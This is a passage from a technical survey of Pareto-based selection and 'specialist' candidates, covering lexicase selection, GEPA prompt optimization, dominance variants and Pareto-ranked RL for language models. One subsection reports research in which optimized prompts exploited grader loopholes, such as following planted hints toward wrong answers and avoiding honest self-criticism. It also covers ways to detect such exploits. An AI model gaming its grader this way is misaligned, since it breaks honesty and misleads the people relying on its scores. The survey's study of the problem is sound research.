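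They became interested in specialists because of one earlier run, in which a single parent produced 45 correct programs in one generation. That parent and its own parent were both in the worst quarter of their generations by total error, and the grandparent was nearly the worst of all.

To test whether this held more generally, they removed the programs with the worst total error before choosing parents. The strictest filter kept the best 100 of 1,000 programs, and the loosest kept all of them. They tried ten filter levels on eight programming problems, with both lexicase and tournament selection.

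Lexicase selection found significantly fewer correct programs on all eight problems as the filter became stricter. Tournament selection, which serves as a control, showed no significant relationship on any of them. This shows that a smaller pool of parents isn't harmful in itself. Tournament selection rarely picks the removed programs anyway. Without the filter, it took 3.3% of its parents from the worse half of the population, while lexicase selection took 7.9%.

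Specialists may help by keeping the population varied. The filter made programs behave more alike on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, it made them behave more differently, yet lexicase selection still found fewer solutions, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Code that handles one kind of input might also become one branch of a complete solution. Helmuth and colleagues leave open how specialists turn into solutions.

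### GEPA and prompts that win on a few tasks

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) applies a similar idea to language models. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced it as a way to improve a model's instructions without changing the model itself. It repeats these steps until it runs out of budget:

1. It picks a parent from a pool of prompts and runs it on a few training tasks.
2. A language model reads the results and any written feedback, then rewrites the prompt.
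3. If the new prompt has a higher average score on those few tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set.

GEPA treats each validation task as a separate score when it picks a parent. It finds the prompts with the best score on at least one task, drops any that another prompt dominates, and chooses among the rest at random. The chance of choosing prompt *p* is

$$\Pr(p) = \frac{f(p)}{\sum_q f(q)},$$

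where *f*(*p*) is the number of tasks on which *p* has the best score, including ties. A prompt with a poor average can therefore become a parent if it solves a task that no other prompt solves. As *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out, dropping a prompt at this stage doesn't delete it from the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

This is close to lexicase selection, which also picks only candidates that are best on at least one test. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, 2023) approximates lexicase's selection probabilities with a similar count of the tests on which each candidate is best. This version is faster and solved about as many problems as the original.

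Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parents with Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks. HotpotQA requires facts from several documents, IFBench tests instruction following, HoVer requires checking claims, and PUPA requires using an outside model without leaking private data.

| Parents | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
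| Always the best average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| The four best averages | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA's Pareto rule | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

The Pareto rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, about twice as much as always picking the prompt with the best average score. In one plotted run, the search with the best-average rule found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. But the comparison doesn't include a search that picks parents at random, so it can't separate the benefit of specialists from the benefit of trying more than a few parents.

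Later tests show that GEPA's gains depend heavily on the task. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026). On the maths benchmark MATH-500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt.

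### Checks on what a specialist contributes

The three searches differ in what their scores measure and in what happens to specialists at the end.

| Search | What one score measures | How a specialist gets ahead | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with NSGA-II | Error or size | By being tiny | A person picks from the front |
| Programs with lexicase selection | Error on one test | By solving some of the tests | A program must pass every test |
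| Prompts with GEPA | Success on one task | By solving some of the tasks, or by exploiting the grader | The best average |

The easiest check is to score a few trivial candidates, such as a one-node formula or an empty answer. If one of them gets the best possible value on a score, any rule that protects the leader on that score will protect useless candidates. Size and brevity fail this check. Individual program tests are different because passing each one is part of what the user wants, although a trivial program may pass a few by luck.

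This difference may matter more than what is being evolved. Ding and colleagues also got good results on symbolic regression, the same kind of problem where NSGA-II got stuck. In their experiments, each score measured accuracy on one data point, and none rewarded small size. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

GEPA's rule would work badly if the scores were separate goals instead of examples of one goal. The useless answer S beats the decent answer G on brevity and format and loses only on correctness (0.1 against 0.7), so the rule would pick S as a parent twice as often as G. If a third answer scored 0.8 on correctness and 0.1 on everything else, G would no longer be the best on any score, so the rule would never pick it.

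Even scores that all measure the real goal may have too little in common for a shared Pareto front to help. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended GEPA to code and other text, and let searches for several problems share one front. Sharing helped with programs for graphics chips, where a trick that speeds up one operation often speeds up others. It hurt when the task was packing circles into a square, where the best arrangement changes unpredictably with the number of circles. The score fell from 2.636 for a separate search to 2.631 when seven problems shared a front and 2.597 when eleven did.

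#### Real ability or an exploit

A specialist can also lead on a score because the grader has a loophole. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, gave GEPA three tasks with known loopholes. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for choosing that answer. In another, the model had to criticize its own word puzzle solutions, but honest criticism could lead the grader to mark them down.

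GEPA generally found prompts that exploited the loopholes, so the measured reward rose while the true reward fell. In these runs, Biddulph and Carroll asked the model that rewrites the prompts to look for exploits, so the results don't show how often GEPA would find them without that instruction. Choosing the final prompt by average score, as GEPA does, doesn't prevent this, because a prompt that follows the hints gets full marks on half of the questions and can still answer the other half correctly, which gives it a high average.

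Evolved prompts have the advantage that a person can read them. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. The measured reward fell and the true reward rose, as one would expect if those passages were exploits. But looking for suspicious passages isn't enough. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found that nearly half of the words in GEPA's best prompt were a memorized answer key. The key looked like cheating, yet it earned no extra reward even on the training questions whose answers it contained. On 500 questions about new topics, the prompt still raised the average reward from 0.702 to 0.781.

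So judging a suspicious passage requires deleting it and seeing how the measured reward and an independent check of the real goal change. If only the measured reward falls, the passage was an exploit. If both fall, it was helping with the real goal. If neither changes, it was clutter.

#### Whether the offspring improve

evoNSGA-II's success count is easy to copy in other searches. For each kind of parent, record how many offspring it produced and how many beat the population's median on the main goal. If specialists receive a third of the places and almost never have a successful offspring, they are probably wasting them.

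However, this count can miss benefits that take more than one generation to appear. In the run with 45 correct programs, the grandparent's crucial child was itself in the worst quarter of its generation. A count based on the median would have recorded that child as a failure, even though it produced all 45 solutions in the next generation.

An agent's current score is also an unreliable guide to how much its offspring will improve on it. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested four methods, including GEPA, that improve the prompts, tools or code around a language model. In each of four settings, the same procedure produced three offspring from each method's final agent. The highest-scoring agent's offspring never had the largest average improvement over their parent. This may be partly arithmetic, since the offspring of a high-scoring parent have a higher score to beat.

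They also checked how often the selection rules of three of the methods, including GEPA, would have picked the agent that improved the most. On average, the three rules picked that agent 17.5% and 8.8% of the time in the two settings with banking tasks, and 59.5% and 55.7% of the time in the two with coding tasks, compared with 25% for a random choice among four agents. The best-average rule is therefore not safe, and a cleverer rule may not beat chance on a new problem either.

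A better test is to repeat the experiment of Helmuth and colleagues by comparing several ordinary runs of the search with several in which the worst half of the candidates by overall score cannot become parents. If the restricted runs end with worse results on fresh tests, the specialists were helping, and if they end with better results, the specialists were hurting. If nothing changes, the specialists may be harmless, or the search may hardly have used them as parents. The test takes twice as many runs, but it can also detect benefits that take several generations to appear.

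#### The final choice

A search can use specialists as parents without returning one to the user. Helmuth and colleagues counted a program as a solution only if it passed all the training tests and then a larger set of unseen tests. GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score. GRPO trains a single policy, so it has no comparable final selection step.

Choosing by the average works only if the average is reliable, and GEPA often reuses a small validation set many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) compared GEPA's validation scores with scores on 600 unseen items, using a budget of 1,000 evaluations. The table shows the improvements, in percentage points, for runs with 16 validation items.

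| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two measures differed by at most three points, but the real gains did not clearly grow, even when Hu and Tang raised the budget to 2,250 evaluations. A small validation set leaves more of the budget for trying new prompts, which may make up for choosing between them less accurately. The small set mainly made GEPA's estimate of its progress less accurate.

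Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for how large a gain luck alone can produce. If a search compares *k* candidates on the same *n* items, and none of them is truly better than the starting prompt, the best one will still appear to be better by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where σ is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's score. In one of their HotpotQA runs, with nine candidates, 100 items and σ = 0.181, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA reported a gain of 1.3 points, and the score on unseen questions fell by 0.8. In a MATH-500 run the formula gave 3.4 points, GEPA reported 6.0, and most of the gain held up on unseen problems. The formula assumes independent candidates and gives too high a figure when there are only a few of them. For four candidates, according to Hu and Tang, the second factor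 should be about 1.03 instead of 1.67.

A more direct check is to score prompts on a small set of items that the search never uses. Hu and Tang tried this in simpler searches that, unlike GEPA, always built on the current best prompt. They scored the first and latest prompts on 64 such items, which took a tenth of the resources the search used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a real improvement, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

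## Removing degenerate specialists without losing good extremes

Some methods, such as evoNSGA-II, limit how many tiny formulas may survive, which reduces the damage from specialists without changing which candidates count as better. Other methods change the comparison so that a large advantage on one score can outweigh a small deficit on another. These methods differ in what the user has to decide beforehand and in which good candidates they remove along with the bad ones.

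### A minimum exchange rate between scores

People often can't say exactly what one score is worth in terms of another, but they can name a minimum. Ikeda and colleagues compare this to currencies. The exact exchange rate between dollars and euros is hard to guess, but a dollar is surely worth at least 0.1 euros, and a euro at least 0.1 dollars. Their remedy, α-domination, uses such minimums. For each pair of scores, the user sets a number α_*ij*, meaning that a gain of one unit on score *j* is worth at least α_*ij* units on score *i*. If lower scores are better, the comparison of *x* with *y* uses

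$$g_i(x,y) = f_i(x) - f_i(y) + \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_{ij}\,\bigl(f_j(x) - f_j(y)\bigr).$$

Candidate *x* α-dominates *y* if no *g_i* is positive and at least one is negative. If every α_*ij* is zero, this is ordinary dominance.

In Test-2, the point (12, 6) is worse than the very bad point (8, 40) by 80 on the first score, but better by 80 on the second and by 1,564 on the third. If all the rates equal α, only the first score is in doubt:

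$$g_1 = 80 - \alpha\,(80 + 1564) = 80 - 1644\,\alpha.$$

This is zero or less when α is at least 80/1644, or about 0.049. Ikeda and colleagues tried three values of α, one of which is below this threshold.

| α | *g*₁ | Does (12, 6) α-dominate (8, 40)? | Part of the optimal line that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −468 | yes | *x* from 5 to 15 |
| 1/9 | −103 | yes | *x* from 2 to 18 |
| 1/100 | +64 | no | *x* from 0.2 to 19.8 |

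With α = 1/3, the population gathered closest to the optimal line but left half of it empty. With α = 1/100, it covered nearly the whole line, but more points far from the line survived. Even this small rate makes (8, 40) easier to remove, because every point with *y* = 0 and *x* between about 7.35 and 8.96 α-dominates it, whereas ordinary dominance requires *x* to be exactly 8.

The ends of the line disappear because the trade-offs there are so lopsided. At *x* = 2, a small step to the right gains nine times as much on the second score as it loses on the first, so α = 1/9 removes everything to the left of that point. This ratio grows without limit as *x* approaches 0, so any positive α removes (0, 0), which has the best possible first score. Ikeda and colleagues consider this a benefit because they doubt a person would choose such an extreme as a final solution.

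The rates also depend on the units. Recording the third score in units a hundred times larger would reduce the advantage from 1,564 to 15.64 and raise the threshold for α from 0.049 to 0.84. So a single rate for all pairs makes sense only if the scores have comparable scales.

*An angle dominance criterion for evolutionary many-objective optimization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adds that a large α makes a search more likely to get stuck in a local optimum. Using more scores can also make results worse. Zheng and colleagues tested MultiGPO, which uses the same kind of rule, and measured how far its results fell short of what it achieves when every candidate is Pareto-optimal. On the flat-front problem, the average shortfall rose from 0.04 with three scores to 0.09 with four and 0.12 with five.

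### Mixing each score with the average

Pang, Ishibuchi and Shang, in *NSGA-II With Simple Modification Works Well*, leave the algorithm alone and change the scores. They blame dominance-resistant solutions for most of NSGA-II's poor performance on problems with many scores. Their modified version replaces each of the *m* scores with a mixture of that score and the average of all of them:

$$u_i = (1-\lambda)\, f_i + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j.$$

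The user chooses λ between 0, which changes nothing, and 1, which replaces every score with the plain average. A candidate that is excellent on one score and terrible on another no longer has an excellent score on anything.

This is α-domination in another form. Collecting the terms shows that ordinary dominance on the modified scores is the same as α-domination on the original ones with a single rate of

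$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda}{m - (m-1)\lambda}.$$

For λ = 0.1 and three scores, the rate is about 0.036, so (12, 6) would still not remove (8, 40). With ten scores, the same λ gives a rate of only 0.011. The method is easy to add to existing software, but λ does not directly show the exchange rate the user is accepting.

### Ignoring small differences

With ε-dominance, the user names the smallest difference that matters on each score, ε_*i*. Candidate *x* ε-dominates *y* if

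$$f_i(x) - \varepsilon_i \le f_i(y) \ \text{ for every } i,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one score. Some versions use a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

In Test-2, a tolerance of 2 on every score widens the line of points that dominate (8, 40) into a strip about 0.2 wide and 80 long. A random sampler would hit this strip about once in 600 tries. But (12, 6) would need a tolerance of 80 on the first score, because this rule doesn't take into account the size of its advantage on the third.

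Two candidates that are close together can ε-dominate each other. Le and Landa-Silva point out in *Obtaining Better Non-Dominated Sets Using Volume Dominance* that a candidate can even ε-dominate one that dominates it in the ordinary sense. Under α-domination, a candidate that dominates another in the ordinary sense always still dominates it.

Deb, Mohan and Mishra avoid this problem in *Evaluating the ε-Domination Based Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm* by dividing the score space into boxes with sides of length ε_*i*. Their algorithm, ε-MOEA, keeps an archive with at most one candidate per box and compares boxes by ordinary dominance. If two candidates in the same box don't dominate each other, it keeps the one closer to the box's best corner. On the standard problem ZDT1, a run of ε-MOEA took about 1 second, compared with 18 seconds for NSGA-II and nearly ten minutes for SPEA2, another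 well-known algorithm.

This method, too, loses good extremes. ZDT1 has two scores that range from 0 to 1 along its front. With ε = 0.05, a candidate with a first score below 0.05 and a second score between 0.75 and 0.80 eliminated the four boxes above it, so the archive had no candidates with a second score above 0.80. On DTLZ1, which has three scores and a flat front, ε-MOEA's candidates were slightly closer to the true front than those of the other four algorithms. But they dominated a smaller volume than NSGA-II's (0.301 compared with 0.313), mainly because the corners were missing. On DTLZ8, ε-MOEA removed most of the bad candidates that ordinary dominance keeps, but some remained.

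Deb and colleagues defend the gaps by arguing that the user doesn't care about differences smaller than ε. This is reasonable if ε reflects the user's preferences, but in their own experiments they often chose it to produce about 100 solutions instead. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (2020) describes a compromise that combines boxes with a trade-off rule and applies that rule only within a small neighbourhood, so that more of the extremes survive.

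### Excluding unlimited trade-offs

The idea that some Pareto-optimal extremes are not worth having is older than evolutionary algorithms. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation that became a journal article in 1968, called them improperly efficient. Suppose that higher scores are better. A Pareto-optimal candidate *x\** is properly efficient if there is a number *M* such that, whenever another candidate *x* beats it on some score *i*, *x* is worse on at least one score *j* for which

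$$\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x^*)}{f_j(x^*) - f_j(x)} \le M.$$

In other words, there is a limit to how much any switch away from *x\** can gain per unit of loss. Geoffrion's example has one variable, *x* ≥ 0, and the scores *x*² and −*x*³. The point *x* = 0 is Pareto-optimal because any increase in *x* lowers the second score. But moving to *x* = 0.01 gains 0.0001 on the first score and loses only 0.000001 on the second, a ratio of 100, and moving to *x* = 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,000. A person who wants more of the first score has little reason to stay at 0.

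The two ends of the optimal line in Test-2 are improperly efficient for the same reason. Moving from (0, 0) to (*d*, 0) improves the second score by 40*d* − *d*² and worsens the first by *d*², so the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as *d* shrinks. *Towards multiobjective optimization and control of smart grids* (2019) gives an applied example in which every efficient point is properly efficient except the extremal ones.

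Proper efficiency removes very little. The rest of the line in Test-2 qualifies. So does every non-dominated candidate in a finite set, because the definition only requires that some limit *M* on the ratios exists, and a finite list of ratios always has a maximum. *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions* (2019) describes a stricter version that fixes the limit in advance. With two scores, ties aside, a limit of *M* has the same effect as α-domination with α = 1/*M*. With three or more, the rules differ because α-domination adds up all the gains and losses, while Geoffrion's test compares one gain with each loss separately.

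Geoffrion also proved that a candidate that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is always properly efficient, with *M* equal to (*m* − 1) times the largest ratio between two weights. For three scores with weights of 4, 1 and 1, *M* is 8. So choosing weights also limits the trade-offs a person can end up with. If the set of candidates is convex and the scores are concave functions, the converse holds too, and every properly efficient candidate maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights.

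### When a good extreme looks like a bad candidate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions*, argue that these repairs remove extremes that a user might want. Their simplest test problem has two variables between 0 and 0.5 and two scores to minimize:

$$f_1 = (0.5 - x_1 + x_2)^4, \qquad f_2 = (0.5 + x_1 - x_2)^4.$$

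If *t* = 0.5 − *x*₁ + *x*₂, with *t* between 0 and 1, the scores are *t*⁴ and (1 − *t*)⁴. Every candidate is Pareto-optimal, so there is nothing to remove. But the front is extremely convex, meaning it bends sharply towards the ideal point (0, 0).

| *t* | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.656 |
| 0.3 | 0.0081 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Moving from *t* = 0 to *t* = 0.1 improves the second score by 0.344 and worsens the first by only 0.0001. A dominance-resistant solution likewise has a rival that is slightly worse on one score and much better on another.

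Wang and colleagues ran six algorithms on this problem and then on MOP-CH, which has both an extremely convex front and dominance-resistant solutions. MOEA/D-PBI and MOEA/D-Gen split a problem into many single-score problems, each aimed at a different part of the front. SMS-EMOA gives priority to candidates that add the most to the population's hypervolume.

| Algorithm | Two-score problem | MOP-CH with three scores |
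|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | reaches the ends | trapped by bad candidates |
| ε-MOEA (ε = 0.06) | centre only | many bad candidates |
| NSGA-II with modified scores (λ = 0.1) | centre only | no bad candidates, but nearly all near the centre |
| MOEA/D-PBI | centre only | misses many near the corners |
| MOEA/D-Gen | centre only | good coverage, several bad candidates |
| SMS-EMOA | reaches the ends | best overall, but misses many near the edges |

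Some of these failures come from the settings. With a tolerance of 0.06, one candidate near the centre, with scores of about 0.060 and 0.065, ε-dominates almost everything with a better first score. With λ = 0.1 and two scores, only candidates with both scores below about 0.28 remain undominated, although the front extends to 1.

The repairs help when bad candidates are the main difficulty. On mDTLZ1, a problem with three scores and many dominance-resistant solutions, the average error was 1.03 for NSGA-II and between 0.02 and 0.03 for the five repaired algorithms. Across four such problems, the repaired algorithms had a lower error than NSGA-II in 17 of 20 comparisons.

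On MOP-CH with three scores, NSGA-II had a hypervolume of 0.006, while the other algorithms had between 1.05 and 1.12. These similar values don't show the missing extremes, because the end points of such a front add almost nothing to the volume, so the plots of the final populations are better evidence here. With ten scores, even the best algorithm, MOEA/D-PBI, reached only 0.01, and SMS-EMOA was too slow to run with five or more scores.

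With smaller values of ε or λ, more bad candidates survived, and with larger values, nearly all candidates gathered in the centre. MOEA/D-Gen kept some bad candidates at every setting. SMS-EMOA, which measures volume from a reference point, did best when that point was at a distance of 5 from the population's worst scores. At 3 it missed some extremes, and at 10 it put many candidates on the edges. Wang and colleagues could tell that 5 was the best setting because they knew the true front, which a user normally doesn't.

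Whether the lost extremes matter depends on what the scores measure. Geoffrion expected few people to want them, as did Ikeda and colleagues. Wang and colleagues think they may be the best choice for somebody who cares mainly about one score, and mention satellite mission planning as an application. Reducing the first score in their test problem from 0.0001 to 0 could matter a great deal if it were the probability of a fatal accident, but hardly anyone would notice if it were a delay in seconds.

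In principle, a further search can distinguish degenerate specialists from good extremes. It would try to improve the suspect's worst score while allowing the other scores to worsen slightly, then repeat with smaller and smaller allowances. For (8, 40), the possible improvement never falls below 1,600, because moving to (8, 0) makes no other score worse. For the end of the convex front, it shrinks from 0.344 at an allowance of 0.0001 to 0.039 at 0.00000001, and eventually to nothing. But this requires a separate, very precise search for every suspect, and none of the six algorithms does this.

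### Deciding which score may give way

The same difficulty arises with graded answers. Suppose three answers are scored on correctness, brevity and format, where higher is better. The decent answer G scores 0.7 on all three, the useless answer S scores 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0, and a long, correct answer V scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. None of them dominates another. A good rule would remove S and keep V, an extreme that many users would want. The table shows when a comparison with G removes S and when it removes V.

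| Rule | Removes S | Removes V |
|---|---|---|
| The same α for every pair of scores | never, if α is below 1 | if α is at least 1/3 |
| The same tolerance ε for every score | if ε is at least 0.3 | if ε is at least 0.2 |
| The same trade-off limit *M* for every pair | if *M* is below 2 | if *M* is below 3 |
| Correctness worth at least α of brevity or format, all other rates zero | if α is at least 0.5 | never |

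Tightening any of the first three rules removes V before S. A single α never removes S because S and G have the same total score, so S's higher scores on brevity and format fully offset its lower score on correctness. Modified scores give the same result because they are equivalent to a single α.

A rule that counts wins does even worse. Liu and colleagues describe (1−*k*)-dominance, in which one candidate dominates another if it is better on a large enough share of the scores on which they differ. At *k* = 0.5, two wins out of three are enough, so S dominates G.

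Only the last rule in the table removes S and keeps V, because it lets a gain in correctness make up for a loss of brevity but not the other way round. A minimum acceptable score for correctness could also remove S and keep V. Every repair adds information about acceptable trade-offs that dominance leaves out, as an exchange rate, a tolerance or a limit. Here the missing information is that brevity and good formatting can't make up for a wrong answer, and a single number applied equally to all the scores can't express that.

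## Using Pareto ranking to train a language model

Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, ordinary RLHF discards its sampled responses once a training step has used their rewards. It doesn't use dominance to choose which responses to keep, and it has no tie-break that protects the shortest answer. A specialist can survive only as a kind of response that the policy keeps producing. If short wrong answers get above-average rewards, the policy will produce more of them.

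Dominance matters again if a developer uses it to rank the sampled responses, or keeps several policies and chooses between them later. Ranking is riskier because training moves the policy towards whatever ranks well, even if it is useless, whereas a person choosing between policies can ignore a useless one.

### ParetoPO

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, introduced ParetoPO for models that can call tools, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. The aim is to get correct answers with few calls, so each response has two rewards. The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tool reward is

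$$r_{\text{tool}} = \exp\bigl(-\alpha\,|N_{\text{call}} - N_{\text{optimal}}|\bigr),$$

where *N*_call is the number of calls in the response, and *N*_optimal is the smallest number in any correct response to the same question so far. The penalty α is 0.7.

Training starts with one pass through the data using GRPO on a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.6 on the task reward and 0.4 on the tool reward. After that, ParetoPO uses Pareto ranks:

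1. The policy samples eight responses to a question, and each gets its two rewards.
2. Goldberg's method sorts the responses into ranks, with the non-dominated ones in rank 1.
3. A response in rank ρ gets a base advantage of *N*_rank − ρ + 1, where *N*_rank is the number of ranks.
4. The weighted sum adjusts the advantages within each rank.

The final advantage, which goes into the GRPO update, is

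$$A_i = N_{\text{rank}} - \rho_i + 1 + \beta\,(\hat r_i - 0.5).$$

Here *r̂_i* is the weighted sum, rescaled so that the lowest in the rank is 0 and the highest is 1. If all the sums in a rank are equal, *r̂_i* is 0.5. With β = 0.5, the adjustment is at most 0.25 in either direction, so a response cannot overtake one in a better rank.

This formula can place a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose that the policy found a correct answer with one call in an earlier pass, so *N*_optimal is 1, and that it now samples these four responses to the same question:

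| Response | Task reward | Tool reward | Weighted sum | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 calls | 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Wrong, 1 call | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Correct, 4 calls | 1 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, 3 calls | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.75 |

The wrong answer with one call is in the first rank because no other response uses so few calls. The correct answer with four calls is in the second because the correct answer with three calls dominates it. The average advantage is 1.5. If the update compares each response with the group average, as GRPO normally does, it makes the one-call wrong answer more likely and the four-call correct answer less likely. The weighted sum would always rank the correct answer higher, since a correct answer gets at least 0.6 and a wrong one at most 0.4. This example follows from the published formula, but Li and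 colleagues don't discuss it.

The problem mostly goes away if the group also includes a correct answer that makes only one call. This answer dominates the other four and gets an advantage of 3. The others drop by one rank, but their advantages stay the same because there is now one more rank. The wrong answer with few calls still outranks the correct answer with four calls. But the group average rises to 1.8, slightly above the wrong answer's 1.75, so the update no longer favours the wrong answer.

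### Why cheap wrong answers did not take over

The experiments show no such collapse. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ParetoPO solved 80.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, using 0.9 calls on average. When Li and colleagues replaced Pareto ranking with GRPO's usual advantages, the model solved 77.0% with 1.0 calls. The difference is only 15 problems out of 500, and they give no error bars for it. But ParetoPO also had the best or equal best accuracy on all seven benchmarks, with both a smaller and a larger model.

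The most likely explanation is that the two rewards hardly conflicted. Training on accuracy alone gave 77.8% with 2.1 calls, so many of those calls were unnecessary. If the policy often finds a correct answer with the fewest calls, most groups will contain a response that dominates the wrong ones that make few calls. For example, if 30% of its responses to a question are correct with the fewest calls, a group of eight contains at least one such response 94% of the time. If only 2% are, it does so 15% of the time. Any harm should therefore occur mostly on hard questions. But on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder problems, the smaller model solved nine, compared with seven for the best alternative, though that is a very small sample.

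The definition of *N*_optimal also helps, because only correct answers can lower it. A wrong answer therefore gets no extra reward for using fewer calls than a correct one needed. In the example above, a wrong answer with no calls would get a tool reward of 0.50, while a reward that simply favoured fewer calls would give it 1. The initial training on the weighted sum probably matters less, since accuracy was still 78.5% without it.

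Accuracy did fall when the weights strongly favoured the tool reward:

| Weights (task, tool) | MATH500 accuracy | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 78.7% | 1.1 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 80.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 78.2% | 0.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 71.5% | 0.6 |

With either of the last two settings, the wrong answer with one call would have the highest advantage of the four in the example. Accuracy was still 78.2% with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which suggests that such groups were uncommon. The drop to 71.5% may also come from the initial training, which uses the same weights. Either way, a developer who uses Pareto ranking still has to choose weights.

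The weights matter more as the number of rewards grows. With three independent rewards, a group of eight has about 4.5 non-dominated responses on average, by the earlier formula for random scores, and only the weighted sum separates them. If all eight are in the first rank, their scores are a rescaled weighted sum, and GRPO's normalization gives the same advantages as the plain weighted sum. Li and colleagues point out that sorting small groups takes little compute, but this doesn't help Pareto ranking distinguish responses in the same rank.

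### Training on clear comparisons only

ParetoPO ranks every response, including those that dominance can't compare. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, propose a method called POLPO that leaves such pairs unranked. It gives each response a score that measures how much more likely the response has become under the policy than under a fixed reference model:

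$$s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The Plackett–Luce model, a standard formula, turns these scores into a probability for every possible ordering of the group. It fills the places from best to worst, picking each response from those left with probability proportional to exp(*s_i*). POLPO adds up the probabilities of all orderings that respect every dominance relation and trains the policy to increase this total.

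However, leaving a pair unranked doesn't mean treating the two responses equally. In the four-response example, the correct answer with three calls dominates both the correct one with four and the wrong one with three. The wrong answer with one call also dominates the wrong one with three. Five of the 24 possible orderings respect all these relations. If the policy starts out identical to the reference model, the first update pushes the responses in these directions, leaving out the common factor β:

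| Response | Dominates | Dominated by | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 calls | 2 | 0 | +0.62 |
| Wrong, 1 call | 1 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Correct, 4 calls | 0 | 1 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, 3 calls | 0 | 2 | −0.68 |

POLPO would also make the wrong answer that takes little compute more likely. But Yamashita and colleagues designed it for a different situation, in which each score is a pass or fail on one requirement and a good response must pass them all. In that situation, a specialist that passes a rarely passed test is useful because the policy needs to learn to pass that test too.

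In one experiment, a very small policy had to assemble a program for FizzBuzz, an exercise in which multiples of one number become "Fizz", multiples of another become "Buzz", and multiples of both become "FizzBuzz". There was one test for each input from 1 to 60. With the numbers 3 and 11, only the input 33 requires "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO trained on the share of tests passed had an average pass rate of 98%, but its chance of passing the test for 33 was 0.03%. For POLPO, that chance was 99%. A program that passes the test for 33 but fails most others has a low pass rate, but only another program that passes that test can dominate it.

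Across three pairs of numbers, POLPO reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 samples on average. GRPO trained on the pass rate did so in seven runs, within a limit of 512,000 samples. GRPO rewarded only for passing every test never did. A version of POLPO that ranked programs by pass rate was also less reliable than the original, so the advantage doesn't come only from the new loss function.

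*GPDPO* adds a term based on dominance to ordinary training. It builds on GD²PO, which skips any response that is above the group average on one reward and below it on another. That filter would skip the cheap wrong answer in the example, but also both correct ones. In training runs for tool use, about a quarter of the skipped responses exactly matched the correct sequence of tool calls, and nearly nine in ten of the skipped responses dominated another response in the group or were dominated by one. GPDPO uses these comparisons to train the policy to prefer the dominating response in each pair, with a weight of 0.1 relative to the main objective. It beat GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO on the tool-use benchmark API-Bank. Its pairwise term would also initially favour the cheap wrong answer in the example, although the small weight limits the effect.

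### Rewards based on hypervolume and other indicators

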